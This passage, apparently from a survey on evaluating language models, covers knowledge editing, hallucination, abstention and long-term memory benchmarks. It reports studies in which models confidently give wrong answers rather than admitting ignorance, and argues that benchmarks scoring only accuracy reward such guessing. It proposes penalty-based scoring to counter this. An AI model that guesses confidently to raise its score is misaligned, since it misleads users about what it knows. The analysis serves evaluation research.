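Models can also learn from ordinary text that the latest statement is usually the current one. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further pretraining of Google's Gemma 2 9B on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. A model trained on the same records in random order later needed 1.8 times as many steps to overwrite a fact. Training on text therefore need not make a model prefer old facts, and the order of the training data can change that preference.

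### How editing tests overstated success

Editing methods succeed about 96% of the time on the usual tests, but Yang and colleagues found a 38.5% success rate under realistic conditions. Part of that gap came from teacher forcing, which can count tokens as correct in an answer the model would never write. For example, one question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose the name is four tokens long and the edited model still begins with a different name. The test then replaces the wrong first token with the correct one, and the model easily predicts the other three. The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so this edit gets 75%, even though a user would see only the wrong name.

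Yang and colleagues tested five editing methods on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions, changing the test conditions one at a time. This table averages their results over the five methods. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| The exact question used for the edit, with teacher forcing | 97% |
| Instructions added before the question | 80% |
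| The model writes the answer itself | 61% |
| Another language model judges whether the answer is right | 54% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 34% |

Yang and colleagues found that removing teacher forcing lowered the average score by 19 points when they had first added instructions, but by only 4 points when they had not. When the prompt used exactly the same wording as the edit, the model nearly always started its answer correctly, so teacher forcing had few early mistakes to hide. With added instructions, the model started wrongly more often. In that setting, GRACE scored 41% under teacher forcing and 4% when the model wrote the answer itself. Teacher forcing is therefore most misleading when the wording of a question has changed since the edit, as it usually has in real use.

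On the realistic test, average success fell further, to about 9%, when the researchers made 1,000 edits to each model one after another. The best method averaged 40%, but it preserved few of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

These scores don't distinguish an edited model that repeats its original mistake from one that invents a new answer, although the two failures may need different fixes.

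### Scoring only the words that changed

Perplexity over a long text can obscure how well a model predicts the few words that state a fact, so an obvious remedy is to measure perplexity on those words alone. In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) took a step toward this using Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii". They compared monthly versions of the database to separate changed facts from unchanged ones. They then trained the small model GPT-2 Large on the parts of Wikipedia that had changed.

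After the first monthly update, perplexity on the changed facts fell from 365 to 284, while perplexity on the unchanged facts rose from 386 to 409. In gaining new knowledge, the model lost some of its old knowledge, which a single average over both groups could hide. The values are high because each fact is written as a subject, a relation and an object side by side, which don't form a natural sentence.

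*TiC-LM* (2025) explains that Jang and colleagues measured perplexity on the whole string, including the subject and relation. In *When to Review* (2026), Atreya, Batra and colleagues scored only the object, given the subject and relation. If a subject takes five tokens, a relation two and an object one, the object is one of eight tokens averaged in the first measure and the only token scored in the second.

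Atreya and colleagues used this measure on Llama 3.2 3B to compare ordinary training on new text with spaced repetition, which also repeats older examples. Examples are repeated sooner if the model's perplexity on them is high. The last column of the table comes from a separate multiple-choice test on older Wikipedia articles.

| Training | Perplexity on changed facts | Perplexity on unchanged facts | Correct answers about older articles |
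|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,961 | 2,263 | 50.2% |
| New text only | 5,713 | 6,706 | 43.0% |
| Spaced repetition | 2,519 | 3,052 | 51.6% |

Perplexity correctly showed that training on new text alone did the most damage, but it was a poor guide to how many answers would change. It nearly tripled while accuracy fell by seven points, and under spaced repetition it rose by about 30% with no loss of accuracy. The facts and the questions came from different sources, so the two measures needn't agree exactly. The success of spaced repetition also suggests that perplexity can help decide what a model should review, even if it can't show whether the model will answer correctly.

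The "changed" facts in this experiment didn't test correction. The public version of TemporalWiki dates from 2021, before the end of Llama 3.2's training data, so Atreya and colleagues treat both groups of facts as tests of whether the model retained what it already knew. Even in the original study, the changed group included facts that were new to the database and so had no older version to replace.

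The most important omission is the old answer, whose probability neither group of researchers compared with that of the new one. Jang and colleagues give the example of the dominant coronavirus variant, which changed from Delta to Omicron near the end of 2021. Suppose an update raises the probability of "Omicron" from 0.01 to 0.20 and lowers that of "Delta" from 0.60 to 0.50. If each name is one token, perplexity on the correct answer falls from 100 to 5, but the model still answers "Delta". Scoring both names would reveal the problem:

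margin = ln p(new answer) − ln p(old answer)

The margin rises from −4.09 to −0.92, but it is still negative, so the old answer remains more likely than the corrected one. Computing the margin takes only one more teacher-forced run per question. However, even a positive margin would not rule out that a third answer is likelier than either, or that the model would give both the old and corrected versions in its answer. Someone has to read the model's output to check for these cases.

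Comparing those written answers before and after an update can show changes that overall accuracy misses. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) counts how many questions go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong. If an update corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and makes 60 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 120 answers have changed.

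## Saying "I don't know"

A model can't recall a fact it has never seen, so its most useful answer is "I don't know." In the access-code experiments, a model that couldn't recall a code wrote "1234567890". Next-token loss rewards accurate probabilities, which can help a program decide when to abstain, but it doesn't measure whether the model abstains when it should.

### Accurate probabilities and a wrong date

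Next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its lowest expected loss by giving each continuation its true probability. Suppose a text states a person's birthday and the model has no information about that person. If we ignore leap years and treat every date as equally common, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Its loss is then ln 365, or 5.90 nats, for the whole date. If it instead puts half its probability on 7 March and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates, its expected loss rises to 6.57 nats. But even a model with the lowest possible expected loss will be wrong 364 times in 365, whichever date it writes.

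The model's probabilities are still calibrated, since about one in 365 of the dates that it assigns a probability of 1/365 will be right. Calibration therefore doesn't measure how often a model answers correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

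A calibrated probability for the words "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because it reflects how often writers use those words, not whether the model has the information. Biographers who can't find a birthday usually leave it out. Suppose 90% of the answers to birthday questions in a collection of questions and answers give a date and 10% say "I don't know". A model without the information gets the lowest possible loss by copying these proportions, so if it samples answers from its probabilities, it makes up a date nine times in ten.

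Under greedy decoding, the result depends on details unrelated to what the model knows. If dates start with the day of the month, the most likely first token of a date has a probability of about 3%. The first token of "I don't know" has a probability of 10%, so the model always abstains. If only 1% of the writers had admitted ignorance, the model would always write a date.

Making the model more honest would also raise its loss. If a developer increased the probability of "I don't know" from 0.10 to 0.99, the expected loss on those answers would rise from 5.63 to 9.46 nats, because most of the texts give a date.

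The probabilities can still reveal ignorance. A program could decline to answer when the 365 values are nearly equal. However, a model that strongly favors one date may still split its probability between different ways of writing it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures uncertainty over meanings rather than exact words. Both approaches add a decision rule that isn't part of next-token loss.

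### Why writing true statements is harder than recognising them

A hallucination is a plausible false statement from a model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala showed that calibrated models must sometimes hallucinate about facts they can't work out from their training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

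Their argument assumes that the training text contains no false statements. It compares writing with an easier task, which is to classify statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements in this test come from the same source as the training text and are true. The other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

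error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source.

The proof covers two kinds of classification mistake. The first is accepting a false statement. The model writes each statement it accepts with a probability above 1/E, while the test includes each false statement with a probability of only 1/(2E), so these mistakes are at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test. The second is rejecting a true statement. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects have the same total probability under the model as in the source. The model gives each of them at most 1/E, so the true ones together get at most V/E, and the rest of the total goes to false statements.

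In the birthday example, there are 364 false dates and one true date. The ignorant model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates but not for the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of 50%. Since the model accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, which matches the actual rate of 364/365 to two decimal places.

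A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated if the source always gives a date. Training on next-token loss discourages such miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration with a quantity δ, and show that δ is the rate at which the loss changes when one scales the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum should have a δ close to zero. Lowering the loss therefore tends to produce calibration, and a calibrated model has to make some things up when it lacks information.

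The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinate. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

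### Facts that appear once in training

How often a base model hallucinates depends on how many questions concern facts it has never seen. Suppose the training data contain a million birthday questions with answers, and 200,000 of them concern a person who appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of new questions from the same source will concern people who don't appear in the data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate must be at least roughly the singleton rate, their term for the share of training questions about people who appear only once.

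The number of facts that appear once in the training data matters only because it indicates how many others are missing. The theorem doesn't imply that models forget those facts. Even a model that had memorised all million answers would make up birthdays for people it had never seen.

The exact bound is looser than the 20% suggests. With N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

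hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 possible wrong dates, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only 7.7% with a million training examples, but rises to 18% with a hundred million.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. One person's birthday must not help predict another's, each fact must have a single correct answer with a single wording, and users' questions must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues admit that the last assumption is unrealistic, but say one may expect even more errors without it. That doesn't always follow, because users who asked mostly about celebrities would run into fewer gaps in the model's knowledge. The theorem's error rate applies to answers sampled from the model's probabilities, so greedy decoding could give a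 different rate.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier Kalai–Vempala framework has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. If a model is trained on Wikipedia, the framework counts any of the model's statements that are absent from Wikipedia as hallucinations, even true ones. The 2025 version partly avoids this problem because errors can be defined as false statements, but it still assumes that everything in the training text is valid.

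Another difficulty is that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though few references should appear only once, since authors publicise their work on personal pages, in CVs and in later papers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. These inventions don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they show that the singleton rate leaves out an important source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

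### Tests that reward guessing

Developers have many ways to reduce hallucination after pretraining, so the theorem doesn't explain why finished models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true even of guessing a birthday at random, with one chance in 365 of being right. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, might give "I don't know" fewer points than an answer containing hallucinations.

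Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what this can do to a ranking.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the table is therefore due to its abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

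These figures show an incentive, but not how strongly it affects developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy. On another test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. Some developers evidently accept lower scores in exchange for fewer wrong answers.

### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

Penalising wrong answers removes the advantage of guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring each question as follows:

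- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for abstaining
- −t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. If t were below 0.6, the same model should answer.

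| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Unlike next-token loss, which rewards good probabilities, this score rewards good decisions. At t = 0.75, a model that is 80% sure and a model that is 99% sure should both answer, and both get one point if they are right, but their losses on that answer would differ. The two measures are compatible, since a model with calibrated confidence in its answers could apply any threshold, but a low loss alone doesn't mean that it will.

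Error penalties are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues mainly add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when the penalty is low, as in a quiz, and be careful when it is high, as in a question about a lift's capacity. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

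They tried this on SimpleQA with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The arrows in this table go from the score without the method to the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Accuracy, told to make its best guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
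| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty, it raised every score. The small gains in the middle column are weaker support for open rubrics, because the researchers changed the method there. Abstaining made no sense under those instructions, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers.

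The models adjusted only partly to the stated penalty. They abstained more as it rose, but without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A stated threshold is also somewhat artificial, as Kalai and colleagues concede, because users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

### How well current models abstain

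In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions nobody could answer as asked, because they had false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were little better at abstaining, or declining to answer. Since larger models usually have lower next-token loss, this is indirect evidence that lower loss doesn't improve abstention. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

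The models may have some of the information they need to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. They told models to answer only if confident. Their index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with t at 0.5. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. Some of the figures below are derived from these definitions and are approximate.

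| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues also found that a high score on their company's general intelligence index did not reliably mean a good score on this test.

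Models have improved a lot since then, though the company has also revised the test. In the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model at 79%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates at 4%. In an earlier edition, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which means that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. So when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer nearly three quarters of the time instead of saying it didn't know.

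A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The lowest rate in that earlier edition, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It almost certainly predicts text much worse than Claude Fable 5.1, but it rarely gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. A model that declines every question gets a rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. *KGHaluBench* includes a fairer comparison between two models that each described 38.8% of subjects correctly. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30.0% and abstained on the other 31.2%, while Gemma-2-9B hallucinated on 58.7% and hardly ever abstained.

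Some widely watched tests now penalise guessing, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience in the company's main intelligence index. Another of the company's indexes uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining.

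### Confident mistakes about a user's history

An assistant with an external memory also has to recognise when its memory doesn't contain the answer. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, July 2026) compared several memory systems using invented users with up to nine weeks of chats and emails. Each system selected stored information and passed it to the same answering model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the most and least accurate of the four systems in the longer test.

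| | Most accurate system | Least accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 972 | 972 |
| Right | 86.4% | 72.9% |
| Wrong, with a specific answer | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| Wrong because the model abstained | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Specific wrong answers as a share of all errors | 93.9% | 62.7% |

The more accurate system made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but only 8 of its 132 errors were abstentions. The rest were definite wrong answers, such as a wrong date. This makes its typical error harder to notice, because a user who is told "I don't know" can look through old emails, but a wrong date comes with no warning.

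The difference in the share of specific wrong answers persisted when a language model from another company regraded the answers. With this stricter second judge, the shares were 85.4% and 62.5%. But the accurate system's advantage in total specific errors mostly disappeared, since all four systems gave specific wrong answers to about 23% or 24% of the questions. The study used synthetic histories and only one answering model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other assistants.

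Every system used the same answering model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the model's next-token loss on any fixed text was the same across systems. How it failed still depended heavily on the information it received from memory. A developer could not have used a published loss for the model to predict which memory system would lead it to abstain and which would lead it to give a wrong date.

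## Which later responses count as evidence

To show that an assistant remembers its users, a developer has to test its later responses, and the right test depends on what the developer is claiming. An assistant may repeat a user's dietary rule when asked and still recommend a restaurant that serves nothing she can eat. Song and colleagues therefore propose a scheme that matches each kind of claim about test-time training to the evidence needed to support it.

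### Three levels of claims

The scheme has three levels, and each one supports different wording.

| Level | Typical evidence | What a developer can say | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to a stream or domain | Lower loss on the next part of a text, or better scores on the same kind of task | Updates help the model predict this kind of text or do this kind of task | The model learns facts about its users |
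| Storage inside the model | Higher answer likelihood, or finding a code hidden in a long text | The model stores or compresses information under the tested conditions | The assistant has a lasting memory |
| Changed behaviour in use | Correct later responses after the original statement is gone, with other abilities intact | The assistant remembers this kind of information in this setting | It remembers other kinds of information, or works as well for other users |

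A correct answer to one direct question shows only that the update worked for a narrow form of prompt, so it isn't enough for the last level.

Song and colleagues worry mainly about what they call evidence migration, for example when one paper carefully reports that updates lower the loss on long books and a later paper cites it as progress towards assistants that learn about their users. To see what published tests support, they screened 41 records available by April 2026 and coded 24 of them. Ten supported claims about adaptation (three of these were close to the next level), and eight supported claims about storage. The other six were benchmarks that test assistants' memory directly. None of the 18 papers on training methods reached the level of changed behaviour.

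One author did all the coding, and the search targeted particular topics, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. Some of the coding is also debatable. A table in the paper places TTT-E2E at the level of storage, partly because its developers tested it on hidden codes, while the main text lists it under adaptation. Adaptation seems the better fit, since TTT-E2E found the codes about as often as its 8,000-token window alone would allow. Moving it to adaptation would not change the main finding.

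### A test for each claim

Song and colleagues list the minimum tests for each claim and don't expect every paper to run every test. The first five rows of this table follow their list, with invented examples. They have no separate test for abstention, so the last row follows the questions Spencer used.

| Claim | What the user said earlier | Later test, without that statement | Outcomes to count separately |
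|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Her locker number is 318 | Ask directly, in other words, and after an unrelated conversation | Right, wrong, no answer |
| Preference | She prefers trains to planes for short trips | Ask for a travel plan where both would be reasonable | Follows it, ignores it, applies it too widely |
| Correction | Her appointment has moved from Tuesday to Friday | Ask for the current day | New day only, old day only, both, neither |
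| Procedure | Invoices above £500 need two signatures | Give the assistant a new invoice to process | Applies the rule, only repeats it, applies it where it doesn't belong |
| Action by an agent with tools | Refunds now go to a different account | Ask for a refund without naming the account | Right action, wrong action, outdated action, leaked information |
| Abstention | Nothing about her blood type | Ask for her blood type | Says it doesn't know, makes up an answer |

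When a question is delayed, the events during the delay matter more than its length. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, gave a memory program ten facts in sequence but let it keep only the latest five. The program could always find a fact if no more than two others had arrived since. It found 58.5% of facts after three to five newer ones had arrived, and none after six to nine. The program would have scored perfectly on a test with a single short delay.

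Preferences are harder to test because a model can follow one by chance. A model that recommends the train 70% of the time, whatever the user has said, would score 70% on users who prefer trains. Giving half of the test users the opposite preference corrects for this. The model would then score 70% on one half and 30% on the other, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

For agents, a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct action. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents had the right fact in their input but failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the memory system. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) makes the task more realistic by leaving a detail out of the request, so the agent has to realize it needs something from an earlier conversation. Another reason to test actions is that a program can often check them exactly, for example by comparing the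 account number in a refund with the right one.

Testing abstention requires questions whose answers the user never gave. Spencer used both these and questions with false premises, such as when someone sold a boat they never owned. An assistant that remembers nothing can pass both kinds by always declining, so a fair test mixes them with answerable questions. In Spencer's experiments, a model with no memory still got 15% to 17% of the questions right, perhaps partly because declining was correct for some of them.

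An assistant that stores personal information needs further tests. Song and colleagues suggest asking it to delete a fact and then checking that it no longer uses it. They also suggest teaching it something about one user and checking whether another user can extract it. Deletion and privacy between users are both harder to guarantee when the information is in a model's weights than when it is in a database.

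### What to compare the result with

A score on these tests means little without comparisons. Song and colleagues recommend several, all with the same questions and scoring:

- The model without the update shows what it could already answer or guess.
- The model with the original statement in its prompt shows whether it can do the task at all, which was doubtful for many of the procedures that Song and colleagues tested.
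- An external memory shows whether updating the weights was worthwhile.
- Unrelated questions, asked before and after the update, show what else the update changed.

Song and colleagues also compared keeping updates with resetting the model, using 32 passages of continuous text. One update on the first part of a passage lowered the loss on the next part by 0.063 nats. When the model kept its updates from passage to passage, the loss fell by 0.384 nats, about six times as much.

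Song and colleagues' external memory used BM25, a standard keyword search method. In the easy condition, it found the right sentence for all 48 questions about access codes. They then made the search harder by rewording the stored sentences and adding decoys that gave a backup code for the same archive. The search never ranked the right sentence first in this condition, but ranked it in the top three for 47 questions. No model answered questions in this harder test, so the result shows a weakness in the search but not how many final answers would have been wrong.

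A memory that passes on only the top result would have failed every time, but one that passes on the top three would usually have given the model the right sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* Their system, RAW-RAG, cuts the original conversations into short pieces and finds the 128 closest in meaning to the question. A second model ranks these, and the system passes the best 15 to the model that answers. Passing on one piece instead of 15 lowered the average score on one benchmark by 11.7 points.

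RAW-RAG is a deliberately simple baseline, with no summaries and no program that edits old entries. It still came first among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons on four benchmarks. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.13 points on LongMemEval, which is less than one of the benchmark's 500 questions. In the seventh comparison, it trailed another memory system by 1.5 points, and giving the model the whole history beat RAW-RAG by 20 points.

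Bao and colleagues also reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that several used weak retrieval baselines, such as searches that returned very few results or had no second ranking step. A memory method that beats such a baseline may have no advantage over a good search. Neither may a method that stores facts in weights, though Song and colleagues say that a weight update doesn't have to be more accurate. It could be useful because it is faster or works offline, as long as its developers measure that advantage too.

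### Remembering, answering and using

A correct response requires the system to keep the information, pass it to the model, and use it well. Huang measured these steps separately with a small language model, FLAN-T5-large, and 300 questions. The memory kept five of ten facts and passed on up to three that matched the question. The needed fact reached the model for 47.3% of the questions, and the model answered 36.3% correctly. The published figures imply these counts:

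| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The needed fact reached the model | 104 | 38 |
| The needed fact did not reach the model | 5 | 153 |

Four in five wrong answers came after the memory failed to supply the needed fact, so a better memory would have helped most. But even when the model received only the needed fact, it answered just 74.7% correctly. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes at that stage. The model also gave five right answers without the fact, so a right answer doesn't prove that the memory worked. Some of the five may be coincidences, for instance because another fact in the prompt had the same value.

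Larger tests also show that models answer some questions wrongly even when they have the right memories. *DyadMem* (2026) gave 20 models the right memories, and they answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When the models had to build and search their own memories, the average was 57.4% for proprietary models and 47.7% for open-weight ones. The open-weight models had saved only 15.1% of the information they should have, yet they still answered almost half of the questions correctly. A developer could not have told from the answers alone how much was missing from the memory.

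A model can also fail to use facts that a request doesn't mention. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GroupAssistBench, built from 50 real group chats in Chinese with about 80,000 messages. It has 1,374 recall questions with reference answers and 1,021 requests for help with no fixed answer. In one chat, nine people planning a trip move their departure from 1 May to 30 April. Someone later asks the assistant to post a reminder about booking tickets and travel costs. A good reminder uses the new date and counts all nine travellers, but the request mentions neither.

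Another language model scored the responses. For recall, it counted how many of the reference facts an answer contained. For requests, it gave points for respecting the relevant facts and being helpful, and deducted points for mistakes such as using the old date. These results all come from one answering model, GPT-5.6-terra.

| What the model could read | Recall | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Information selected by EverMemOS, the memory system with the best recall | 0.621 | 0.247 |
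| The whole chat up to that point | 0.570 | 0.431 |
| Messages found by keyword search | 0.539 | 0.370 |

Someone who chose among these three memory systems by recall score would have picked EverMemOS, which was the least helpful in use.

The two columns come from different questions and scoring rules, so they can't show how many remembered facts went unused. Hu and colleagues therefore looked at 497 facts that were needed both to answer a recall question and to fulfill a request. EverMemOS recalled 66% of these facts but used only 65% of the ones it recalled. Models that could read the whole chat recalled 47% to 70% and used 73% to 85% of the ones they recalled.

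Across six memory systems, 36% of the unused facts never reached the model when it handled the request. A question about the departure date makes clear what to search for, but a request for a reminder may not. The model had the other 64% in its input but still didn't use them. When the researchers added a step that checked whom each fact concerned and whether it still applied, EverMemOS's use score rose only from 0.247 to 0.279.

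The scoring may be too strict in places because a response gets credit for a fact only if it reflects the fact explicitly. A plan that stays within someone's budget without mentioning it could lose points. However, the scoring model matched the majority of three people on 89.3% of 1,152 judgments, almost as often as the people agreed with each other (89.8%). It also ranked the three systems in this check in the same order as each person did.

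### When a model fails for the wrong reason

Tests of behaviour have validity problems of their own. A wrong answer may mean that the model doesn't have the information, or only that this particular question didn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that came just before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the relation. (If a band played its first concert at a certain club, one question asks for the club and its reverse asks for the band.)

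GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. When allowed to reason first, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A test that forbids reasoning will therefore underestimate how many facts a product that allows it can recall. A wrong answer fails the user whatever its cause, but developers need to know the cause because more training on the same facts may not help a model that has already stored them.

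A model can store information that it fails to produce even in many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They also trained a simple classifier to use the models' internal states to judge whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier rated the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so we can't say these models remembered the facts in any way that would help a user. But their failure to answer doesn't prove that the information was absent.

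Scoring methods sometimes mark correct answers wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring methods. Rigid matching, for example, rejected correct answers that used synonyms. Exact matching is appropriate when a model has to recall an access code, but it could count a user's preference as forgotten when the model describes it in its own words.

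### When a model succeeds for the wrong reason

Models can also pass a memory test without using their memory. In an early version of *MemGym* (2026), models with no memory scored 0.70 to 0.85 because they had learned the answers in pretraining. A later version replaced real names and numbers with invented ones and fixed some other problems. The score without memory then fell to 0.113, compared with 0.808 when the model had everything in memory. Hu and colleagues guarded against the same problem by answering each candidate request with and without the chat history, and keeping the request only if the history clearly improved the answer.

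The way a test is built can also create false successes. Huang found that an earlier version of his test had marked the irrelevant facts with a special word. He recreated the flaw with the question "What is the value?", which doesn't say which fact it is about, so no search method should have done better than chance. The marker still raised one method's score by 9.8 points. A more advanced method scored above chance even without the marker. The question gave it no useful information, but it could tell relevant kinds of facts from irrelevant ones, and it then picked three of the seven relevant facts more or less at random.

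An unfair comparison had caused an even bigger error. The earlier version compared a method that could search the whole history with one that kept only the latest facts. In the rebuilt test, the methods differed by 68.7 points, but only 15.5 of those came from better search and the other 53.2 came from access to the whole history.

### Judges and answer keys

Even a well-designed test needs correct reference answers. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 (6.4%) of the 1,540 reference answers in LoCoMo, a widely used set of questions about long conversations. *LazyMem* (2026) describes a separate check in which three experts found 19 wrong reference answers among 314 questions (6.1%).

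If a judge followed the faulty answer key strictly, a system that got every question right would score about 93.6%. The two best memory systems in one of Bao and colleagues' LoCoMo comparisons scored 93.7% and 93.1%. At that level, a higher score could mean that a system remembers more or that its answers happen to match more of the key's errors.

Judges make mistakes as well. The same audit by penfieldlabs found that LoCoMo's language-model judge accepted up to 63% of answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. The judge in *EvalMem* (2026) did much better, agreeing with people on 96.7% of answers. But the four disagreements included long answers that mixed the current fact with outdated details, and answers to unanswerable questions that hedged before making a guess. Tests of correction and abstention need to catch these mistakes, so a judge with a high overall agreement rate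 can still be unreliable for claims about correction and abstention.

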